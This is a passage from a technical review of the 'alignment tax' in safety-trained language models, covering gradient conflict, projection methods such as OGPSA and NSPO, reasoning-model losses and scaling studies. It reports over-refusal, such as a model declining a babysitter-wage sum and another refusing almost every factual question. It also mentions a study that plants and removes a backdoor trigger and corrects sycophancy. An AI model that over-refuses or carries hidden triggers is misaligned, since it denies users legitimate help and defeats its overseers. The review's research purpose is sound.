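Advantages of 1.0 and −0.1 give 0.82, which passes the 0.8 threshold used in the main experiments, while 1.0 and −0.8 give 0.11. Both versions then shrink the update for prompts that have lost many of their responses.

The researchers trained on general instructions from Alpaca, with equal weights throughout. The table gives average scores over test prompts from Alpaca, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

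| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, useful | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless | Llama-3.2-3B, useful | Llama-3.2-3B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then normalise | 4.87 | 5.98 | 5.17 | 6.34 |
| Normalise each reward, then add | 5.06 | 6.14 | 5.22 | 6.30 |
| The same, with the soft filter | 5.15 | 6.19 | 5.22 | 6.34 |
| The same, with the hard filter | 5.16 | 6.24 | 5.27 | 6.35 |

On Qwen, normalising the rewards separately, a form of rebalancing, helped more than the hard filter. The gains on Llama were small. The reward models used in training again scored the answers, and the paper doesn't report how much the results for this task varied across repeated runs.

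Liu and colleagues measured conflict as the share of responses whose advantages had opposite signs. Conflict persisted throughout training on helpfulness and harmlessness, but often faded during training on tool calling (choosing and filling in calls to software). A stricter threshold for the soft filter also gave higher average scores, as one would expect if filtering helps.

Their most informative experiment doubled the number of responses per prompt from four to eight. Without any filter, the Qwen model then scored 5.16 for usefulness and 6.24 for harmlessness, the same as with the hard filter and four responses. The measured conflict was generally higher with eight responses, yet the filter's average benefit fell from 0.103 to 0.024. The filter is therefore more likely to work by reducing noise than by removing conflict, since more conflict should otherwise have increased its benefit.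 An advantage estimated from only four responses often has the wrong sign, and dropping responses with mixed signs removes some of these errors. Sampling more responses reduces the same errors directly but takes more computing.

Another ablation comes closer to isolating conflict, though only for tool calling. The researchers trained on either the half of the responses with the least cancellation or the half with the most, so both sets were the same size. Models made the correct call 61.84% of the time when trained on the low-cancellation half, 60.67% when trained on the high-cancellation half, and 61.57% when trained on all the responses. These differences could easily be due to chance, since scores varied by about 2 points between runs in the main experiment with the same model and rewards.

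Filtering also throws away useful examples. *GPDPO* (2026), which proposes an alternative, examined the tool-calling responses that GD²PO's filter had discarded and found that 23% matched the correct calls exactly when training used two rewards, and 27% when it used three. A similar loss could occur in safety training. If some responses to the bomb prompt comply and others refuse, the compliant ones will tend to score above average on helpfulness and below average on harmlessness, and the refusals the reverse. The hard filter would then discard them all, and the policy would learn nothing from a prompt on which the two objectives conflict.

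## Is the alignment tax caused by gradient conflict?

Safety training can make a model worse at tasks that involve no danger, such as arithmetic, programming or keeping to a word limit. This loss of general ability is the alignment tax. For reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training to after it. This definition covers drops from any cause, and gradient conflict is only one possible cause.

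Suppose safety training changes the weights by $\Delta$. If $L$ is a loss that measures general ability, $g$ its gradient and $H$ the matrix of its curvature, then

$$\Delta L \approx g\cdot\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} H\,\Delta$$

The first term is gradient conflict, and it is positive when the safety update points uphill on the ability loss. The second term is the same for $\Delta$ and $-\Delta$. Near a minimum of $L$, where $g$ is almost zero, the second term raises the loss whichever way the weights move, so further training on almost anything else will reduce ability somewhat, which is ordinary forgetting. This drift can lead to gradient conflict later in training, as it can with helpfulness and harmlessness.

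### Early measurements

OpenAI observed the alignment tax in 2022, when InstructGPT scored lower on some standard language tests after RLHF. The company responded by mixing updates on pretraining text into the RLHF updates. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class this as rehearsal, an old method for reducing forgetting in which a model keeps training on earlier material while it learns something new. Rehearsal can reduce the losses, but it takes more compute, and developers have to tune the mixing ratio.

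*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) measured the tax during training and found that it grew as the policy's reward increased. Of the remedies it compared, model averaging, which interpolates between the weights from before and after RLHF, gave the best trade-off between reward and ability. Averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and test scores. The RLHF model was therefore below the Pareto frontier, and part of its tax was not needed for the alignment it achieved.

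*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) found that models merged by averaging recovered their language abilities but lost much of the reward that RLHF had gained. To address this, the paper proposed merging at every training step instead of once at the end.

### Large losses in reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reported much larger losses in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every question has the same short reasoning followed by a refusal. The other dataset, a sample of SafeChain, has long chains of thought. The harmful score is the share of harmful test questions that the model answers harmfully.

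| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain lowered scores by 7 points on average, although the drop on AIME24 amounts to only three of its 30 problems. SafeChain also removed only about half of the harmful answers, so its lower alignment tax could reflect weaker safety training.

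Results from two other models suggest that the tradeoff between safety and reasoning varies by model. Training on SafeChain lowered a DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, or two questions out of 198, on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points without making the model any safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek model lost little because a related model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the text resembled the DeepSeek model's own.

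Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this explanation directly. They asked the smaller s1.1-7B, the model they were about to train, to reword the safety data. If a rewording was too long or commented on the task, they kept the original text. The prompts and the decision to refuse stayed the same. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and 38.3% on three safety tests.

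| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own wording | Safety, original wording | Safety, own wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, rewording removed about three quarters of the tax and lowered safety by 3 points. If the aim of refusing harmful requests itself conflicted with reasoning, rewording should have made little difference. Rewording could still have reduced gradient conflict, since new words produce new gradients, but that conflict would be with the style of the data, not safety. The model's own versions may also be longer than DirectRefusal's stock reasoning, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wording from that of length. For STAR-1, rewording removed only a fifth of the tax, so something else must explain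 the rest.

The alignment tax may come partly from the amount of training. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals, so most of a 1,000-example run may move the weights without adding much safety.

### Small losses

*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on refusals with LoRA made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while reasoning stayed close to its original level. Updates of rank 1, the lowest possible, were enough. But LoRA doesn't always preserve a model's abilities. In one LoRA run by Cai and colleagues, a Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 87.4% to 20.8%. Sun and colleagues found LoRA worse than full fine-tuning on several ability tests.

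Safety data can also be added much earlier, during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. Before post-training, these models chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for models trained without the documents. After identical post-training, their average accuracy on seven ability tests was 45%, compared with 49% without the documents. Scores on two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA, were each 11 points lower. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the average was 47%.

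These losses are modest, and some may be noise, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with other random seeds. The result also concerns a different kind of safety, since the documents teach a model to avoid deception and power-seeking rather than to refuse requests. Mixing such documents with ordinary text throughout pretraining is also a form of rehearsal, which should limit forgetting.

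### Lost ability or a missing answer?

Some of the largest taxes seem to come more from a failure to answer than from lost knowledge. After training on R1-ACT in its original wording, Xie and colleagues' model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question. A model that had forgotten everything should still score about 10% or more by guessing at random, so this one must often have refused, run past the limit of 5,000 tokens or given no usable answer. The limit probably lowered its score even before safety training, when the reasoning model scored 28.7% and an ordinary model of the same size scored 57.4%.

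The same thing happened in one of Sun and colleagues' LoRA runs. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, their Llama model resisted 99.9% of jailbreak attempts but answered almost no factual questions correctly. It scored 10.3% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would score about 25%, and followed only 17% of the instructions on IFEval, which a program can check. The model had probably learned to refuse nearly everything. All the safe answers in its training data were refusals written by GPT-4o mini, and none of the safety tests included harmless prompts that would have exposed over-refusal.

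Cai and colleagues give examples of both kinds of failure. One fine-tuned model apologised and declined to work out how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour. Another, asked to add up the frogs in two lakes, replied "66" with no working. The correct answer was 81. A third reply gave the correct number of gigabytes on an internet bill, again without the steps the prompt had asked for.

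Their scores suggest that the loss of written steps was widespread. Fine-tuning cut the Qwen model's GSM8K score from 91.0% to 24.2%, but its MMLU score only from 68.6% to 67.8%. The GSM8K prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, while the MMLU prompt asks for a single letter, so a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning will do badly on GSM8K but not on MMLU. Retesting the fine-tuned model with its answers forced to begin with a worked step would show how much of its ability remained.

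### Removing general ability from the safety gradient

Sun and colleagues treat part of the tax as interference between gradients. Their method, OGPSA, uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and computes a reference gradient from a batch of each. It converts the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $U$, and subtracts from each safety gradient the part that lies along them:

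$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}$$

A small step along $\tilde g_{\text{safe}}$ leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. The reference gradients change as the model trains, so OGPSA recomputes them every 5 steps during DPO and every 30 steps during supervised fine-tuning.

Unlike PCGrad's conflict projection, OGPSA removes the component of the safety gradient along $U$ whether or not it conflicts with the reference gradient. Suppose $U$ has the single column $(0, 1)$. OGPSA turns both $(3, -4)$ and $(3, 4)$ into $(3, 0)$. PCGrad would leave $(3, 4)$ unchanged, because it agrees with the reference gradient and a step along it would improve general ability as well as safety.

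The researchers trained on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and compared OGPSA with two alternatives, averaging the model's weights from before and after training, and adding 10,000 general examples. These are the DPO results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, and the WildChat figure is the share of toxic requests the model refuses.

| Test | Before | DPO | DPO with OGPSA | DPO with averaging | DPO with general data |
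|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 67.3 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| AdvGLUE (altered inputs) | 46.3 | 33.2 | 49.6 | 45.4 | 50.3 |
| HHH (judging answers) | 86.6 | 77.9 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 71.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 22.9 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 25.4 | 24.2 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 1.90 | 0.25 | 3.05 | 1.27 | 2.59 |
| StrongReject | 56.6 | 97.7 | 85.9 | 73.2 | 57.3 |
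| WildChat | 15.8 | 42.8 | 38.4 | 30.8 | 15.4 |

OGPSA recovered 87% of the IFEval loss and kept 71% of the StrongReject gain. Averaging recovered 85% but kept only 40%. With general data mixed in, the safety scores barely changed from their starting values, so the model had learned little safety behavior that could reduce its helpfulness. OGPSA is the best of these compromises, although the researchers report only one mixture and one average, and other settings might have done better. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same DPO data lowered IFEval by only 1 point without any of these methods.

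The paper's headline figure, "average gain", is less reliable than these scores. It is the mean of the relative changes on ten benchmarks, measured from the model before safety training. For Llama after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, OGPSA raises it from 19.74% to 32.98%, or 13.2 points. SimpleQA alone contributes 15.8 points. The model scores 0.28% on SimpleQA without OGPSA and 3.28% with it, or about 12 and 142 correct answers out of some 4,300. Because the score before safety training was only 1.90%, this difference becomes a relative change of 158 percentage points. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gain is higher without OGPSA (31.4%) than with it (28.6%).

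That reversal is misleading too, because WildChat dominates the average of the remaining nine. On WildChat, refusals of toxic requests rose from 15.8% to 59.4% without OGPSA and to 45.8% with it, and the low starting point again inflates the difference. IFEval improved by 14 points and AdvGLUE by 9, but these gains barely affect the average. Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores.

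### What did the projection remove?

Sun and colleagues report no cosines between the safety and reference gradients and leave such diagnostics to future work, so we don't know whether the gradients conflicted or how much of the safety gradient OGPSA removed. With one reference direction, OGPSA removes a share of the safety gradient's squared length equal to the squared cosine. If the cosines were as small as those Bhandari and colleagues found between helpfulness and harmlessness, around 0.005, that share would be 0.0025%. Removing such a small part could matter only if it pointed in the same direction at step after step.

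In supervised fine-tuning, the removed part could be much larger, because gradients tend to share a common direction regardless of topic. OGPSA would remove that direction even where it helped general ability. A control run that shrank each safety step by the same amount, without changing its direction, would show whether the choice of direction matters.

Two of the results are hard to explain if OGPSA only prevents damage. On Llama, the SimpleQA score ended above its original level, but preventing damage should at best keep it at that level. On Qwen, adding OGPSA to DPO raised the StrongReject score from 63.6% to 72.6%. Removing part of a gradient can't make the safety loss fall faster on a small step, so the projection must have changed training in some other way.

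An experiment with different reference data suggests that the method may protect a fairly general habit of committing to definite answers. The researchers replaced both reference sets with 200 mathematics problems from GSM8K and repeated the supervised fine-tuning of Qwen. The SimpleQA score rose from 0.79% to 3.44%, almost as high as with the truthfulness examples, although arithmetic teaches a model no facts about the world. A set of helpful answers had raised it only to 1.16%. Mathematics problems and factual questions both call for a definite answer, and refusal training is likely to weaken the habit of giving one.

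### Protecting activations instead

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a stricter constraint. Their method, NSPO, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 and applies to reinforcement learning. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Let the columns of $K$ be the inputs that the layer receives on 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

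$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those examples stays exactly the same. NSPO projects each safety gradient onto updates of this kind. Real inputs leave few directions completely unused, so in practice it keeps the directions in which they vary least.

This also rules out gradient conflict on those examples for any loss. The gradient of such a loss with respect to $W$ has the form $\sum_n \delta_n k_n^{\top}$, where $k_n$ is an input and $\delta_n$ depends on the loss. Its inner product with $\Delta$ is $\sum_n \delta_n^{\top}\Delta k_n$, which is zero because each $\Delta k_n$ is zero. NSPO protects every output on those examples, whereas OGPSA protects only two averaged losses. NSPO would therefore block helpful changes to those outputs as well as harmful ones.

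On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NSPO cut the success rate of harmful requests from HarmBench from 7.5% to 0.2%, while GSM8K accuracy rose from 75.4% to 76.4%. DPO on safety labels lowered GSM8K accuracy to 62.6%. BFPO, which trains on a mixture of safety and general data without NSPO's projection, reached 78.3% and also followed instructions better than NSPO, though its HarmBench rate was higher, at 4.2%. In this comparison, a good data mixture preserved ability as well as the projection did.

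An ablation isolates the effect of the constraint better. Reinforcement learning without any constraint made the models safe but much less able. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved ability but lost much of the safety. NSPO preserved most of the ability and safety. Niu and colleagues conclude that the safety gradient is the root cause of the tax. The ablation shows that the gradient's effect on general-task activations matters, but they don't measure whether it opposed the gradients of those tasks. NSPO still involves a trade-off, since increasing the number of protected examples from 500 to 2,000 preserved more ability but reduced safety.

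### Is the tax an angle?

Young's theory, which treats safety and each capability as directions in a model's activations, also describes how large the tax has to be. Training can shift the activations by a vector of length at most $B$. With several capabilities, the tax rate $\tau$ is the squared length of the part of the safety direction that lies in the space they span. With one capability at an angle $\alpha$ to safety, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given change in capability $\Delta_C$ is

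$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

This frontier is part of an ellipse. If capability must not change, the best safety gain is $B\sqrt{1-\tau}$, so a tax rate of 25% reduces the possible safety gain by only 13%.

The rate has no sign, which is a serious problem when it is used to predict losses. It is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but if the whole budget goes to safety, capability rises by $0.5B$ at 60 degrees and falls by $0.5B$ at 120. Young does describe a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety, but the rate can't distinguish it from a positive one, as the unsquared cosine could.

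The same geometry applies to two safety objectives, such as Young's examples of harmlessness and helpfulness. If $\theta$ is the angle between them when capability is held fixed, both can at the same time achieve a fraction $\cos(\theta/2)$ of the gain each could achieve alone.

| Angle | Cosine | Share of its own best gain that each objective reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.5 | 87% |
| 90° | 0 | 71% |
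| 120° | −0.5 | 50% |

When the gradients of two objectives are at 90 degrees, the objectives are unrelated, but neither can make all of its possible progress because they share one budget. At 120 degrees the objectives conflict, but each can still make half of its possible progress.

Young also argues that holding a capability fixed always eases the conflict between two objectives if one pushes the capability up and the other pushes it down. The proof works only when the objectives don't oppose each other too strongly, so the rule can fail in the cases where developers would most want it. For example, suppose the cosine between the objectives is −0.9 and their cosines with the capability are 0.5 and −0.1. Holding the capability fixed changes the cosine between the objectives to −0.99, and the equal gain falls from 22% to 8%.

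The theory's scaling law divides the tax rate into two parts:

$$\tau = \tau_0 + R(d)$$

Here $d$ is the model's width, the number of dimensions in its activations. The lasting part, $\tau_0$, comes from overlap between the tasks themselves. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation. The remainder, $R(d)$, arises because a network of limited width has to pack unrelated features close together. If $m'$ capabilities overlap with safety only by accident and their directions are random, they add about $m'/d$. For 100 such capabilities, that is 2.4% at a width of 4,096 and 1.2% at 8,192. This remainder doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width. Experiments would have to show whether real taxes fall with size. The lasting part, $\tau_0$, also lacks a sign, so it could be a benefit rather than a tax.

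Measured taxes may be poor evidence about this frontier in any case. Xie and colleagues' two versions of DirectRefusal reached similar safety, with taxes of 39 and 9 points. The angle is a property of the model before safety training, so it was the same for both versions. At least 30 of the 39 points therefore came from how the researchers trained the model, and the starting geometry did not make them necessary.

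### Conflict or drift?

The best case for gradient conflict comes from Cai and colleagues, who applied conflict projection to safety fine-tuning and used gradients from 500 MMLU questions to represent general ability. They also tried updating only a quarter of the attention heads, chosen at random without using gradient information.

| Training | Llama, MMLU | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, safety | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, safety |
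|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 87.4 | 67.2 | 91.0 | 57.3 |
| All heads | 46.3 | 20.8 | 90.6 | 24.2 | 88.7 |
| All heads, conflict projection | 57.9 | 71.0 | 89.8 | 88.2 | 77.0 |
| Random quarter of heads | 52.6 | 75.7 | 94.4 | 71.4 | 78.6 |

On Llama, projection restored most of the lost ability with almost no loss of safety, as expected if gradient conflict had caused the tax. But updating only a random quarter of the weights produced a slightly better GSM8K score and a safer model. On Qwen, projection restored much more of the GSM8K score than random selection did, and both methods lowered safety by at least 10 points. Changing fewer weights therefore removes a large part of the alignment tax by itself, which points to drift as a cause.

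Projection may also have done better on MMLU because the model was learning from MMLU questions. This would be the case if Cai and colleagues followed standard PCGrad, which adds the second task's gradient to the update. On Mistral-7B, projection raised the MMLU score 6 points above the untrained model's, which removing conflict alone would not do.

If the conflict existed from the start, protecting the initial reference gradients should help. Sun and colleagues tested this on Qwen by computing the reference directions once and never refreshing them. After DPO, the model scored 1.50% on SimpleQA, about the same as the 1.57% it scored without any projection. Refreshing the directions every five steps raised the score to 3.35%. The pattern was similar after supervised fine-tuning. The directions that mattered therefore mostly appeared during training, as the drift account predicts. However,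 each refresh also drew a new batch, which may have averaged out some noise.

The reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens safety, is similar. In one comparison by Guo and colleagues, a model complied with 83% of attacks after training on 100 random harmless examples, and still complied with 54% after training on the 100 whose gradients conflicted least with safety.

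## Does the conflict shrink as models grow?

Bai and colleagues found early evidence that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in larger models. They trained reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, multiplying the harmlessness loss by a weight between 1 and 10. Raising the weight from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness comparisons by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Larger models were also less sensitive to the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data.

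The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. In the earlier threshold model, lowering the threshold by 1 raises refusals of harmless requests by 34 percentage points when the separation $d$ is 2. With $d = 4$, the same change raises them by only 14 points, from 2% to 16%.

The effect of RLHF on general ability also depended on model size. On zero-shot tests, where the prompt contains no worked examples, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised that of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. When the prompt included examples, the two large models scored about the same as before RLHF. Bai and colleagues expected the difference between sizes to be partly due to larger models' resistance to forgetting. Their explanation fits the evidence that drift causes much of the alignment tax.

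They also cautioned that the feedback data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited the large models better. In RLHF each policy learns from its own responses, but a reward model trained on a large model's responses may be worse at scoring a small model's. The test format also exaggerated the contrast between large and small models, because the prompts for some tests listed the answer options, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

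### Competition for capacity

Translation models provide a precedent. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, compared models trained on one language pair with models trained on many. They measured interference as the relative change in test loss:

$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{together}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A negative value means that the other languages hurt performance. When 15.2 million English-to-Spanish examples made up a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At about 704 million, the other languages improved performance.

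The researchers also varied how often each language appeared in training. They sampled each language in proportion to its share of the data raised to the power $1/T$, so a higher $T$ gives languages with less data more weight. Czech had the most data, and raising $T$ from 1 to 5 cuts its share of training from about 27% to 11%. The table gives English-to-Czech translation scores, where higher is better.

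| Parameters | Czech alone | 15 languages, $T=1$ | 15 languages, $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 44 million | 22.1 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| 176 million | 23.1 | 22.4 | 21.1 |
| 704 million | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 |

With proportional sampling, the loss from sharing a network shrank steadily as models grew and became a small gain. Earlier work had mostly used a sampling temperature of $T=5$, which still lowered the largest model's score by a point. Shaham and colleagues therefore suspect that poor settings caused some of the severe interference in earlier reports.

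In translation, the input includes a marker for the output language, so two languages never require opposite answers to the same input. More capacity can therefore end their competition for the network's weights, but in safety training it can't resolve label conflict over a single response, such as a working exploit that a security engineer and an attacker might both request.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out how this competition operates in a linear network trained on several regression tasks. A feature's utility for a task is the task's frequency in the data multiplied by the feature's importance to that task. A network with $N$ units ends up with the $N$ features of highest utility.

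Suppose a common task makes up 99% of the data and its features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 1% and has one feature of importance 1. The rare feature has a utility of 0.01, which falls between the common task's ninth feature (0.0122) and its tenth (0.0099). A network therefore needs at least ten units to keep the rare feature, however long it trains. Doubling the rare task's share to 2% would let a network with eight units keep it.

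A similar mechanism could explain a result in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which tested different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data on models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the larger one. The larger model achieved a better balance between unsafe replies and false refusals, which Meta attributes to its being better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. If recognising danger is a rare and complex task, a small model may need to see it more often to retain it. But a larger share of safety data can also increase over-refusal, so a small model's limited capacity may also lead it to refuse more harmless requests.

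Meta compared only two sizes, but *Think Before Refusal* (2025) found a similar trend in the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families. After models were fine-tuned to reflect on safety before answering, the larger ones in each family refused fewer harmless requests than the smaller ones.

### Size or training recipe?

Comparisons across model families are less consistent. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (earlier titled *The Alignment Veto*), Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. They defined the safety tax as the refusal rate on 29 sensitive questions, on topics such as religious tolerance and domestic violence, minus the rate on 47 benign ones. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a tax of 11.5 percentage points.

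Among the 17 alignment-trained models with known sizes, the rank correlation between size and this tax was 0.169 ($p = 0.517$). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.6. A moderate trend in either direction is therefore possible, but the result doesn't support the idea that larger models refuse less.

Training stage had a clearer effect. In the OLMo-3 and Tulu-3 families, the tax rose after DPO and again after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refused 9.3% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose slightly after DPO and then stayed level, so the extra refusals don't indicate lost knowledge.

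These results are compatible with those of Bai and colleagues, because a refusal rate depends on both a model's judgement and its threshold for refusing. A large model with good judgement and a strict threshold can refuse more survey questions than a small model that answers almost everything. Zahraei and colleagues did not pair their survey questions with harmful requests, so the tax doesn't measure how well a model separates survey questions from harmful requests.

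The loss of general ability doesn't fall steadily with size either. When Sun and colleagues gave three Qwen2.5 models supervised safety training, scores on IFEval, the test of following instructions, fell by 5.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 at 3 billion and 7.0 at 7 billion. Relative to its starting score, the smallest model lost the most, at 24%, compared with 6% for the 3-billion model and 11% for the 7-billion one.

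Another kind of tax does shrink as models grow. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how much instruction tuning widens the gap in uncertainty between model and human writing. On its main measure, tuning widened the gap less in larger models of the OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Gemma-3 families. This result is about how predictable a model's prose is, which could improve without any change in how the model handles harmful requests.

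*aiXamine* (2026), a broad comparison of safety and usefulness across models, concludes that how a model balances the two depends mainly on its post-training strategy. It also suggests that complex safety behaviour requires a minimum model size. Both could be true if size limits how good the balance can be and training determines how close a model gets to that limit.

### How much correction does a larger model need?

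Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposed measuring each safety problem separately. If $N$ is a model's size, the effort needed to bring a problem down to a fixed target is

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Canale compares this effort with a budget proportional to $N$. If $\alpha = 0.5$, a model 100 times larger needs 10 times the effort, so safety's share of the budget falls to a tenth of what it was. If $\alpha$ is above 1, the share grows.

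Canale ran two main preregistered studies, fixing the analysis and decision rule for each before looking at any outcome. The first reused public data on small Pythia models that classify spam. The compute needed to make them resist an automated attack at least 90% of the time grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3% to 0.03%. However, the smallest models had trained for 60 rounds and the largest for only 5, which may have inflated the compute figures for small models and made the exponent too low.

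The second study used the same training recipe on seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained small LoRA adapters to correct three problems: false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions; risky answers to questions about topics such as seeking power; and sycophancy, here meaning agreement with the user's stated view. Canale measured how many examples were needed to reach the target while keeping the MMLU score within 2 points of its starting value. In a separate test on models of up to 14 billion parameters, Canale planted a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and tried to remove it.

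| Problem | Compute exponent, all sizes | Interval for the verdict | Exponent from 7 billion up |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | n/a |

Under the preregistered rule, scaling helps with false and risky answers, but the other two results are undecided. For risky answers, a model 10 times larger needed about 30% as many examples, but each example took 10 times as much compute, so total compute still roughly tripled. The high sycophancy exponent above 7 billion parameters was largely due to one unusual run at 72 billion, and it fell to 0.93 after two more runs.

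Larger models' advantage on false answers came partly from their starting point. The smallest untrained model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest 12%, already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own error rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57 and the verdict became undecided. Sycophancy grew with model size without becoming harder to correct. Agreement with the user rose from 61% to 96% across the untrained models, but the number of corrective examples needed stayed roughly flat up to 7 billion parameters and was lower at 14 and 32 billion.

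Canale repeated the tests of false and risky answers on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and reached the same conclusion for each. The conclusion about risky answers, however, depended on including the smallest model. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85 and its interval extended above 1.

Extrapolating from small models is also risky because a problem that adds little to the total correction needed at small sizes can dominate it at large ones. Suppose one problem needs 90 units of correction at 1 billion parameters and grows with exponent 0.5, while another needs 10 units and grows with exponent 1.2. At 1 billion parameters, the total grows with an exponent of 0.57, the average of the two exponents weighted by the correction each problem needs. At 100 billion, the problems need 900 and about 2,500 units, and the exponent is 1.02. Fits on small models miss this rise in the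 exponent. In both Qwen2.5 tests that passed the rule, the exponent rose with size.

The study provides more evidence about the alignment tax than about helpfulness. The smallest Qwen2.5 model reached its target in only one of six runs on false and risky answers, because it lost too much general ability. This agrees with the tax that Bai and colleagues saw in small models. But the study didn't measure whether the corrected models had become less willing to help. Every test question on these problems had two fixed answers, so a model couldn't refuse. Canale's full protocol includes a limit on over-refusal, but the study didn't apply it.

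### Does the tax vanish after dividing by width?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, argues that the alignment tax comes from networks that are too narrow. Young's theory also predicts that part of the tax falls as width grows, but Amin defines the tax differently. By Amin's definition, there is a tax when larger models in a family do better on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, and worse on TruthfulQA. Amin studies 63 base models, which mostly haven't had any alignment training.

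Across eight Pythia models, the two scores correlated at −0.989. After Amin divided both by the model's width, the correlation became +0.963. Four other model families showed the same reversal. Amin concluded that the tax is an artefact of ignoring width.

Dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce this reversal by itself. In the made-up example below, reasoning improves as truthfulness declines, with a correlation of −1.

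| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 35 | 12.5 | 8.75 |

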